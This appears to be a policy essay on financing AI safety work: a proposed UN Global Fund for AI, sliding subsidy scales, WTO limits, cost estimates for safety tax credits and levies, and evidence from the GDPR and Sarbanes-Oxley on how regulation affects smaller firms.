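Guterres's 2025 report proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the money would help countries in the lowest tier reach the next one, and some might go further. The UN classes 92 countries as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the money were split evenly among them, each would get between $11 million and $33 million.

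The fund would pay for skills, computing power, data, models, national strategies and international cooperation, but none of it is reserved for safety research or compliance costs. It would support safety mainly by training officials to write laws and risk-based guidelines for industry. If, for illustration, 5 percent of the fund went to regulators and testing, they would get $50 million to $150 million. The emphasis on access is reasonable in countries that can't yet run a model reliably. Cheap computing is also less risky there than at the frontier, because these countries have far too few chips to compete with frontier developers.

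All contributions would be voluntary. One idea is for technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion in transactions. The UN report compares this with an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments impose that charge, whereas a technology company could refuse to donate.

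The report also suggests bonds like those that fund vaccines. Donor governments make binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those promises so that the money is available immediately. This nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, in the scheme's first five years. Bonds might suit a testing laboratory, which has high start-up costs, but only if governments first agree to repay them.

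So far, the fund has made little visible progress.

- In February 2026, Guterres asked for $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026).
- In July, the president of the General Assembly said that nobody would set up the fund before September and that it was too early to discuss figures, according to Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*.
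- In mid-September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as something Guterres had called for.

As of December 2026, there is no confirmation that the fund has opened or received money. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guterres, the fund's main advocate, is also leaving office after ten years. His successor will have many other requests to weigh. United Nations University estimates that low- and middle-income countries are $4 trillion a year short of the funding needed to meet the UN's development goals.

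American opposition is another obstacle. In his speech to the General Assembly, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Xinhua. A voluntary fund for training and tests would not control anyone, but American money for it would probably be hard to get. The United States pays up to 22 percent under the UN scale. If a fund used that scale and the United States stayed out, the other donors would have to pay about 28 percent more to raise the same amount.

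### Other international offers

Several other groups have announced money for AI, and some of the sums are much larger. In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to establish a $60 billion fund. Guterres warns in his report that several such announcements don't identify a source for the money. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the recent international, regional and philanthropic announcements.

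South Korea plans a global AI hub with international organisations and development banks to apply AI to problems such as health and food security. China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Rival donors could increase the help available, but they could also weaken any safety conditions, since a government that disliked one donor's audit requirement could ask for chips from another donor that didn't require audits.

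A call that Finland and Norway launched in September deals more directly with safety. It asks governments to ensure that countries in all regions have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Leaders and senior officials from countries including Kenya, South Africa, Germany and Singapore endorsed it, but it seems to have come with no funding.

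### A scale based on national income

The Multilateral Fund treats a country as either eligible or not. China still qualifies, although its income per head has risen greatly since 1991. An AI fund could instead reduce its support gradually as a country's income rises.

In this invented scale, donors pay 90 percent of an approved compliance bill in countries where annual income per head is $2,000 or less. The share falls by 7.5 percentage points for each extra $1,000 and reaches zero at $14,000, close to where the World Bank's high-income group begins. The table applies the scale to a bill of $200,000.

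| National income per head | Donors' share | Donors pay | Company and its government pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | $180,000 | $20,000 |
| $4,000 | 75% | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| $8,000 | 45% | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| $12,000 | 15% | $30,000 | $170,000 |
| $14,000 or more | 0% | $0 | $200,000 |

Even in the poorest countries, someone in the country pays a tenth of the bill, which gives them a reason to question the auditor's price. If 500 companies were each billed $200,000 and donors paid 75 percent on average, the programme would cost $75 million, or 2.5 percent of the $3 billion that Guterres wants.

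Decisions about who gets help should consider a recipient's revenue as well as national income. A telephone company with $2 billion in revenue could be based in a country with an income of $1,500 per head. On the scale above, donors would pay $180,000 of the $200,000 cost of testing its customer-service chatbot, although the full cost is only 0.01 percent of the company's revenue.

The fund therefore needs a second test, based on the company. It could give the full share to companies with revenue of up to $50 million, counting all affiliates, and reduce the share steadily to zero at $500 million. The telephone company would then pay its whole bill. A start-up in the same country with $300,000 in revenue would still get $180,000 toward its $200,000 bill. The remaining $20,000 is almost 7 percent of its revenue, so its government might have to help as well.

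Foreign ownership needs its own rule. The Multilateral Fund has generally limited its grants to the locally owned share of a company. If a rich foreign firm owned 40 percent of the start-up, an AI fund with this rule would pay 90 percent of the remaining 60 percent, or $108,000. A local subsidiary wholly owned by an American developer would get nothing. This rule is fair to donors, but it could discourage a start-up from taking foreign investment, so it might exempt small stakes and ordinary venture capital funds.

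A start-up in a rich country would get nothing from this fund, even if it had no money, because its own government can afford to help it.

### Bidding for developers

Rich countries may also use safety subsidies to compete with one another. Suppose a developer wants to build a safety laboratory that would bring either of two countries $40 million a year in taxes and other benefits. If one offers a subsidy of $10 million a year, the other can offer $15 million, and the bidding can continue up to nearly $40 million. The winning country then gives most of its gain to a developer that would have built the laboratory anyway. A poor country would also gain from the laboratory, but it couldn't afford to bid.

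Governments could also compete by weakening their rules. Guterres warned in September that the world can't afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety". If a safety duty costs a developer $6 million a year and the developer threatens to leave, an annual subsidy of the same amount lets the government keep the duty without losing the developer. But other developers, including those that never meant to move, would then have a reason to make the same threat.

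An agreement between countries could limit how much they compete on subsidies. Published research is useful wherever it is done, so governments could support it freely. They could cap payments for a company's own safeguards, as the EU does with other state aid, and disclose every large payment. An agreement would work best if it included the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

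### World trade rules

Trade law limits some safety subsidies but was not written for them, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) seems not to have ruled on one. The WTO's subsidy agreement bans payments that depend on exports or on using domestic goods instead of imports. A country would break the ban on favoring domestic goods if it gave safety grants only to developers that ran their tests on domestically made chips.

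Other subsidies are open to challenge if they favour particular companies or industries and harm another member's interests. General tax relief for research would probably be safe. A tax credit limited to AI safety is easier to challenge, though the complaining country would still have to show harm. The agreement once protected some research aid, as well as aid of up to 20 percent of the one-time cost of adapting existing facilities to new environmental laws. The environmental aid was very similar to a compliance subsidy, but the protection for both kinds of aid expired at the end of 1999.

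The subsidy agreement also covers only goods, while developers mostly sell access to their models over the internet, which is probably a service. The WTO's agreement on services calls for negotiations on subsidies but sets no comparable limits. However, it can require a country to treat foreign suppliers equally in sectors where the country has promised to do so. The consumer tax credit that Arbel proposes would therefore be legally safer if foreign developers could earn the certificate on the same terms as American ones.

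Enforcement is weak as well. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can often block the result by appealing.

The agreement lets the least developed countries use export subsidies that it forbids to richer members, although few could afford large ones. An international fund would probably face fewer legal problems, because the agreement defines a subsidy as support from a government or public body within a member's territory. Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop donors from paying for a Kenyan company's safety tests.

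## What would subsidies cost the public, and who should fund them?

A tax credit costs the government the subsidy rate times all eligible spending, but the public gains only from the research that developers wouldn't have done without it. Any estimate of a national subsidy budget must combine a few published accounts with many assumptions.

### A credit on $1 billion of research

As an illustration, suppose developers spend $1 billion a year on safety research and the government introduces a 25 percent credit on all of it. A dollar of research now costs a developer 75 cents. Its response depends on the price elasticity, the percentage change in research for each 1 percent change in price. If the subsidy rate is s and the elasticity is e, then

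new spending = old spending × (1 − s)^e

| Elasticity | Spending with the credit | Cost of the credit | Added research | Public cost per added dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $250 million | None | No research added |
| −0.5 | $1.155 billion | $289 million | $155 million | $1.87 |
| −1 | $1.333 billion | $333 million | $333 million | $1.00 |
| −1.4 | $1.496 billion | $374 million | $496 million | $0.75 |

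At an elasticity of −1, developers spend as much of their own money as before, and the credit pays for all the added research. At −0.5, their own spending falls from $1 billion to $866 million. Of the $289 million the government pays, $155 million funds added research and $134 million replaces money the developers would have spent themselves.

That $134 million is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders, so society as a whole hasn't lost it. But taxes discourage some work and investment. If we assume each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 20 cents, the credit costs a further $58 million or so.

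### Three national budgets

Developers' current spending on safety is the hardest number to find. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A rough estimate can be made from its computing bill, which was $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, the bill would be $17.9 billion a year. Gan reports that at least 73 percent of compute spending in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers. The same share of Anthropic's annual bill would be about $13 billion.

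Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that safety's share was 6 percent in a sample week in July. If safety gets that share of the $13 billion, Anthropic spends roughly $800 million a year on it. The actual figure may be lower, because the $13 billion includes some computing that isn't research, or higher, because it leaves out salaries.

To estimate a national budget, suppose a country has five frontier developers that each spend $800 million on safety research, 20 mid-size developers that each spend $20 million and 100 small ones that each spend $1 million, for a total of $4.5 billion. The numbers of firms and the spending figures for the mid-size and small ones are invented. Suppose also that the elasticity is −0.5 for the five largest and −1 for the others, since smaller firms usually respond more.

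| Budget | What the government pays for | Cost per year | Share going to the five largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Part of the compliance bills of the 120 smaller developers | $95 million | None |
| Middle | A 25% credit on all developers' safety research | $1.32 billion | 87% |
| High | The same credit, with monitoring of AI models also eligible | $4.04 billion | 96% |

The low budget uses The Future Society's prices, rounded to $1 million for a small developer and $1.5 million for a mid-size one. The government pays 80 percent of the small developer's bill and half of the mid-size developer's. Even large firms' compliance is cheap to subsidize. At the same prices, paying the whole compliance bill of five developers with six large models each would cost less than €35 million a year.

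The middle budget is more than 16 times the basic annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. It would add about $785 million of research, at a cost of $1.68 for each added dollar of research. If the baseline were fixed at current spending, the first year's credit would cost $196 million for the same added research.

The high budget depends on whether safeguards count as safety research. OpenAI puts the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If all five developers had the same overhead on the $13 billion each spends outside customer service, together they would spend almost $11 billion a year on monitoring. A 25 percent credit on that would cost $2.7 billion. OpenAI introduced its monitoring without such a credit, so most of this money would probably reward work that companies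 already do. The government would then pay over $5 for each added dollar of safety work.

An open-ended credit could also outgrow any of these budgets. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was almost four times that of a year earlier. If the five largest developers' computing bills grew fourfold and safety research kept the same share, their credit would rise from $1.15 billion to $4.6 billion. The safety share may also rise, since it was already 12 percent for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A grant programme avoids this uncertainty because the legislature sets the total in advance.

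A credit is also a poor way to reach the most ambitious targets. Gan cites a call by Bengio and other researchers for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. At an elasticity of −0.5, the government would have to pay 97 percent of the cost to raise the share from 6 percent to a third, or about $21 billion a year for the five developers. The formula is unreliable over so large a change, but the public would clearly pay for nearly all of the safety research.

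### Caps and exclusions

The five largest developers receive most of the money, so limiting their share saves a lot. In the middle scenario, a limit has these effects.

| Rule | Cost | Paid to the five largest | Added research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1.32 billion | $1.15 billion | $785 million |
| Cap of $20 million per firm | $267 million | $100 million | $167 million |
| Five largest excluded | $167 million | None | $167 million |

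Capping the subsidy at $20 million per developer saves more than $1 billion, but most of the money still paid to large firms is wasted. A developer reaches the cap with its first $80 million of eligible spending. One that already spends $800 million receives nothing extra for doing more research, so the $20 million gives it no reason to do more. Excluding the five largest developers saves that money too, without losing any more research than the cap does. A cap would work better if the subsidy covered only spending above a baseline, such as each developer's past spending.

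If a subsidy excludes the companies with the most capable models, the public gives up $619 million of added research at those companies, some of which may be impossible elsewhere. The $1.15 billion saved could pay for about 1,900 grants of the average size in Britain's Alignment Project. That project had just over 800 applications, so a government probably couldn't spend the whole sum well on outside researchers in one year. It could start with a smaller programme and keep the rest.

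### Audits and false claims

Checking a large claim costs little relative to its size. At the salaries used earlier, ten specialists working for three months would cost about $1.3 million per developer, or roughly $6.5 million for all five, which is less than 1 percent of their credits. Small claims cost proportionally more to check. Spending $25,000 on each of the 100 small developers would cost $2.5 million, or 7.5 percent of the $33 million they receive. A fixed voucher for an approved test would be cheaper to check, since the official would need only the tester's invoice.

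Relabelling ordinary work as safety work could cost far more than administration. If developers relabelled 24 percent of their claimed spending, as Chen and colleagues estimated for Chinese firms, about $320 million of the middle budget would pay for ordinary work. Spending an extra $20 million on audits would save money overall if it prevented a tenth of that relabelling.

Anthropic classifies compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, Soni reports, and calls its 6 percent figure conservative for that reason. A credit would give developers a reason to classify such work as safety instead, which would expand the credit's base. If such work used another 6 percent of research compute at each of the five largest developers, reclassifying it would double their credits to about $2.3 billion without any new experiments.

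A company could also commit outright fraud by claiming for work that never happened. This is more likely among small, unknown claimants than at a developer preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials could withhold part of the money until the company publishes its results or an approved tester confirms the work.

### Taxpayers, developers or fines?

General taxation would spread the cost widely, at about $4 a year per American for the middle budget, and nearly everyone would benefit if the research prevented a disaster. The polluter-pays objection is that taxpayers would be paying for precautions at companies that can afford them. Tax revenue suits research that is too far from any product for the industry to want it, and public laboratories whose independence from developers matters most.

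A levy on large developers would address the objection. If each of the five had a computing bill as large as Anthropic's, a 1 percent levy on those bills would raise about $895 million a year. The money could fund outside researchers, public tests and methods that every developer may use. Unlike a credit, which would have the public pay for work inside the richest companies, the levy would have those companies pay for safety work that also helps their smaller rivals and the public.

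The levy can leave the companies that pay it better off. Suppose a test for deceptive models costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million. No developer would pay for it alone, although together they would save $100 million. If each paid $10 million, they would cover the cost of the test and each come out $10 million ahead. A voluntary fund has trouble raising this money because each company can wait for the others to pay. The industry's AI Safety Fund has a little over $10 million, about 1 percent of what the levy would raise in a year.

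A compulsory levy also makes recipients more independent than gifts do, because developers can't withdraw it. The government could still divert the money, however. Developers might also cut their own safety research because they feel they have already paid, so a levy needs to come with minimum safety duties.

The government could tax chips, total compute or revenue. Chips are easy to tax because few companies sell them, but the tax would also fall on universities and hospitals, and developers could avoid it by building data centres abroad. A levy on revenue from domestic sales would apply wherever developers kept their chips. If a 1 percent levy exempted the first $500 million, a company with $501 million in domestic sales would pay only $10,000.

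A tax on compute could also make developers safer if the trade-off between safety and performance is strong, as in the race model by Jensen and colleagues, but a 1 percent tax would change little.

Developers could also contribute compute instead of money. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that developers devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, with outside auditors checking the allocation. Companies would publish all the code and outputs from that compute, with limited exceptions. The auditors wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment advances safety or capability, because a company would gain little from passing off capability research as safety research if its rivals could read it. If the minimum were 5 percent of the $13 billion used earlier, each developer would contribute $650 million worth of compute, and the public would pay only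 for oversight. But the developers would still choose the experiments, and they might choose dull ones that reveal nothing awkward about their models.

Recaptured tax benefits and fines are too irregular to fund a research programme. Under Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposed scheme, recapturing 2 percent of the middle budget would bring in only about $26 million. A fine could be much larger, since the EU's usual ceiling of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, but several years might pass before the next fine. If developers behaved well, the researchers would lose their funding. Fines could pay for one-off expenses such as laboratory equipment.

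The levy seems to be the best main source of funding for shared research, with taxes paying for research that must be independent of industry. Companies would probably resist the levy. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times.

### OpenAI's request for a wider chip credit

Developers have also asked for public support. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to widen the CHIPS Act tax credit for semiconductor factories. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*, the company wanted it to cover AI server production, data centres and the electrical equipment that supplies them. It also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for key components. OpenAI argued that this would lower the cost of capital, speed up construction and strengthen supply chains. The request was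 for the whole industry, and it would probably need an act of Congress. As of December 2026, there is no confirmation that Congress has granted it.

Tom's Hardware gives the credit's rate as 25 percent. The tax law professor Andrew Leahey puts it at up to 35 percent in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), probably because Congress raised the rate in 2025 for later projects. At 35 percent, the credit on a $10 billion data centre would cost the government $3.5 billion, well over twice the middle budget for safety research.

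Leahey objects mainly to the lack of conditions. States and towns already give data centres property tax cuts, cheap land and discounted electricity, and he thinks adding a federal credit would subsidise an entire industry whose infrastructure mostly serves its owners. He doesn't oppose industrial policy itself. He thinks companies that want the money should report their energy use and emissions, help pay for the electricity grid, share revenue with local communities and return the money if promised jobs don't appear. They should also disclose every overlapping state and local tax deal.

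A safety credit would face similar criticism, and the same remedies would help. Disclosure, for example, would reveal when a developer claimed state and federal credits for the same experiment. Supporters of a safety credit have a better case than OpenAI had if companies must publish their results and do more safety work than before. Without those conditions, the credit would be another payment to an industry that already has plenty of money. thezvi counts roughly $800 billion in compute commitments at Anthropic alone.

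None of Leahey's conditions concerns the safety of AI models, but a government could add one. If Congress ever widened the chip credit, it could require each subsidised data centre to reserve 2 percent of its computing time for independent safety researchers. This would cost the government little or nothing extra, because it would already be subsidising the building.

### How much is it worth spending?

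All these budgets are small compared with what some economists think society should spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies assign to preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual American output per person of about $85,000. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

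Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, with the danger coming once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. A sum equal to one full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part, the same sum again would remove half of what was left, and so on. If X is total spending in years of GDP, then

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^X

The model gives no weight to future generations. If the initial risk is 1 percent, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, optimal spending is 8.3 percent of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent,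 usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

These results appear inconsistent with their own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years is about $134,000 per person, yet Jones values removing the entire 1 percent risk at $100,000, and the spending removes only a third of it. Jones seems to count all ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If the cost included all ten years, the baseline would justify no spending, because even the first dollars would each return only about 40 cents in lives saved.

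Large spending could still be justified, but only if the risk is higher or safety work is more effective. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, with his other assumptions unchanged, the first dollars spent would return about $2 each. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, which affects the result as much as the size of the risk does.

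*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, estimates the share of its consumption a society would give up every year, forever, to make advanced AI certain to turn out well. The estimate is at least 10 percent, even when the chance of catastrophe is about 1 percent. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their figure is the most that society would pay for complete safety, which no one is offering to provide.

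*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, puts one percent of American GDP at about $290 billion a year. That is roughly 220 times the middle budget. The middle budget would be worth its cost if each year of funding cut the risk of everyone in the United States dying by about 1 in 2.6 million. This is a low bar if safety research works at all well, and it is the same however the money is spent.

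Justifying a large total therefore doesn't show that developers should receive the money. The calculation values a reduction in risk regardless of who achieves it, so the money could go to public testing, university research, vaccines or defences against cyberattacks. At an elasticity of −0.5, a credit on all spending would buy only 54 cents of added research per dollar, while a grant for work that nobody else would fund could buy close to a dollar's worth. Jones uses the cost of Covid-19 as a benchmark, but much of that cost was lost economic activity, so the closest equivalent for AI might be slower development. Jones also points to the "huge externalities" of what AI developers do, and ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

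## Would subsidies change who can afford to stay at the frontier?

A subsidy for safety work leaves a company more money for everything else, so it could help some developers stay at the frontier while others drop out. The effect would be small for most developers, because compliance is a tiny part of what a frontier developer spends. It could be larger for companies that trail the leaders and have thin margins, or if the subsidy steers customers towards certified products.

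### The price of a place at the frontier

Training was once cheap enough for a fixed compliance cost to matter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's training costs: about $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and a 2026 training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending $1 million on compliance would have added almost half to the cost of GPT-3's run, but it would add only 0.3 percent to the cost of a $300 million programme.

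The table compares The Future Society's compliance estimate with other costs. The 2026 figures are rough, and some come from a consultancy.

| Expense | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion | *Sovereign by necessity?* |
| Anthropic's computing for a year | $17.9 billion | Its rate of spending in the first half of 2026 |
| 1,000 researchers for a year | $1 billion | Invented pay of $1 million each |
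| Electricity for one cluster for a year | $92 million | 150 megawatts at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Compliance for one very large model | $1.5 million | The Future Society's estimate |

The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost is 0.05 percent of the price of the cheapest cluster. If the estimate were ten times too low, the cost would still be only 0.5 percent.

Tests that occupy chips cost more. A $4 billion cluster that lasts four years costs $2.7 million a day before electricity, so using a tenth of it for three weeks of tests would cost almost $6 million.

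### When a payment could decide

Suppose a developer has a yearly surplus of M before it pays for required safety work, which costs C. It can stay in business without a subsidy if M is at least C, and with a subsidy of S if M is at least C − S. The subsidy therefore changes whether the developer can stay in business only if M is at least C − S but less than C.

If one of the largest developers spends $800 million a year on safety research, as assumed earlier, a 25 percent credit would pay it $200 million a year. That would cover about four days of Anthropic's computing, or 1.1 percent of a year's. If the cost of training runs keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it rises by 1.1 percent in a little over three days. A safety credit is therefore very unlikely to decide whether such a company stays at the frontier.

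**Well-funded followers.** A follower that spends $20 million a year on safety research would get $5 million from the same credit. If the government also paid half of a $1.5 million compliance bill, the total would be $5.75 million, or 0.6 percent of a $1 billion annual budget. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, less than the price of the cheapest cluster in the table. Help with compliance costs would do little to close that gap.

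Subsidies could change who can afford to stay at the frontier if a new legal duty were expensive enough. For example, if a law required protection against foreign intelligence services and this cost $40 million a year, a follower with a surplus of $30 million would need at least $10 million in subsidies to stay.

Open-weight laboratories that train cheaply are more exposed to fixed costs. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The Future Society's lowest total, €0.8 million, would be about a sixth of that, but a much smaller share of DeepSeek's overall spending.

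A subsidy could save a start-up without bringing it near the frontier. Suppose a start-up has $2 million in the bank and loses $400,000 a month. An $800,000 compliance bill would use up two of its five remaining months. A voucher for 80 percent of the bill would give back 1.6 months, perhaps enough to find another investor. But the start-up still couldn't buy a frontier cluster. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026), which relies on other people's cost estimates, notes that open models lower this barrier only partly, since running and extending them also takes chips and engineers.

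### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Frontier AI laws are too new, and cover too few companies, for anyone to have measured whether they drive developers out. There is more evidence on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing in May 2018. It limits how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of apps leaving the store rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumer surplus, the value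 users get beyond what they pay, would eventually fall by 32 percent.

Most of this loss comes from apps that nobody launched. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns and can withdraw it if it earns too little. The apps that left had very little use, according to a later abstract, *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps* (University of Cambridge). Someone planning a new app has to guess what it will earn, so higher costs also prevent some apps that would have succeeded. After the law took effect, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps.

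Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that Google caused the loss of apps that the study attributes to the GDPR. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also improving its automatic reviews. Its store lost 116,654 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, where the same law applied, lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters before the law and another tenth afterwards, with no sudden drop. The study also has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law, because the GDPR covers any company in the world that handles Europeans' data.

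The one-third figure is therefore probably much too high as an estimate of the law's effect. The law did cause some exits, though. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey reached only developers who were still in business in 2019, so it may miss those hit hardest.

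The law also shifted business towards large suppliers, at least for a while. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg used software to visit more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018 as if from France, and recorded which outside vendors each site used for services such as advertising, hosting and measuring visitors. A week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 percent fewer vendors, and concentration among vendors was 17 percent higher. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially Google and Facebook.

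By the end of 2018, both overall measures had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, vendor use was still 6 percent lower and concentration 6.3 percent higher. Regulators issued few fines that year, so the recovery may partly reflect weak enforcement. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which makes the later figures harder to interpret than those for the first week.

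Investors also reacted to the GDPR. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study of venture deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals for European companies fell 26.1 percent relative to American ones, and 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors made fewer European deals and relied more on local investors to lead them. A fall in deals doesn't necessarily mean that companies closed, but young companies that can't raise money rarely last long.

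The average cost to firms was modest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites studies in which technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 percent and production costs rose by 0.1 to 0.6 percent, with small firms affected most.

Two differences limit how far these studies apply to frontier AI. First, the GDPR restricted the data that many apps used to sell advertising, and 38 percent of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. An AI safety framework doesn't take away a source of income like this, and a compliance subsidy wouldn't replace the lost sales if it did. Second, the GDPR applied to tiny companies, which the main American AI laws don't cover. The effect on vendors is more relevant, because a bank choosing an AI supplier may also prefer a well-known one when it is unsure who complies with the law.

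### Evidence from audits of listed companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer parallel to outside safety audits. Congress passed it after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check that assessment. Congress later exempted many small and young companies from the auditor's check.

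Small companies paid far more for audits relative to their size. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, Fox News reported. Companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. These are total audit fees, so the act didn't cause all of the difference.

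GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) better isolates the cost of the auditor's check by following 98 companies between 2019 and 2023. Audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption from the check. That increase would be 0.04 percent of revenue for an AI developer with $500 million in revenue. The sample doesn't represent all listed companies, and a safety audit could cost much more than a financial one.

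Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley (2009), in *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, tested whether the act drove companies off the stock market. They studied listed companies that had found a buyer, since only a private buyer can escape the act. They compared how the chances of being sold to a private buyer changed for American and foreign companies. Small American companies went private more often in the first year after the act, but there was little effect among larger ones.

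These small companies left before the most expensive requirement, the auditor's check, applied to them. Kamar and colleagues think the companies least suited to the new rules left early. If AI developers behaved the same way, a subsidy that arrived after a new duty took effect would be too late for some of them, so a government should announce both together. The study can't separate the act's effect from that of the stricter scrutiny that American courts, regulators and investors applied at the same time.

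A company can also leave the stock market without closing down, because another company may buy it. If a larger AI developer buys a smaller one, the safety law still applies, but the buyer can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more sales. Costly safety requirements might therefore lead developers behind the frontier to sell to a technology giant instead of going bankrupt.

Exempting small companies from the audit also had drawbacks. GAO examined 100 cases in which companies had to correct their published accounts. Of the exempt companies, 73 percent reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59 percent of the others. GAO also cites studies in which young exempt companies had to sell their shares at a larger discount when they went public, probably because investors knew less about them. A follower might similarly find it easier to win customers and investors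 with a subsidised audit than with an exemption.

### How a subsidy could protect incumbents

An ordinary tax credit benefits profitable companies first. Suppose a profitable developer and a loss-making one each spend $100 million a year on safety research, and the credit is 25 percent. After four years, the profitable developer has received $100 million, while the other has only credits to use against future taxes. That $100 million would buy 2 to 3 percent of a frontier cluster. The difference is unfair, but on its own it wouldn't force the loss-making developer out of frontier development.

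A credit for customers could do much more damage to an uncertified follower. Under Arbel's proposed 10 percent credit, a customer would effectively pay 90 cents for each dollar of certified AI. An uncertified follower with $500 million in revenue would have to cut its prices by 10 percent to match this. At the same sales volume, that would cost it $50 million a year, more than 30 times The Future Society's estimate for compliance. The follower's survival could therefore depend on getting the certificate, even if the audit is cheap.

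The follower may be just as safe and still have trouble getting certified. If approved auditors can certify ten models a year and the five largest developers submit two each, no places are left for followers. The certificate might also require constant monitoring with software that only a large company has. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that AI systems are becoming too large and changeable for human experts to check by hand, so developers will have to automate compliance. Large developers can build the tools themselves. To help followers keep up, a government could reserve some audit places for them and publish a free tool that meets the standard.

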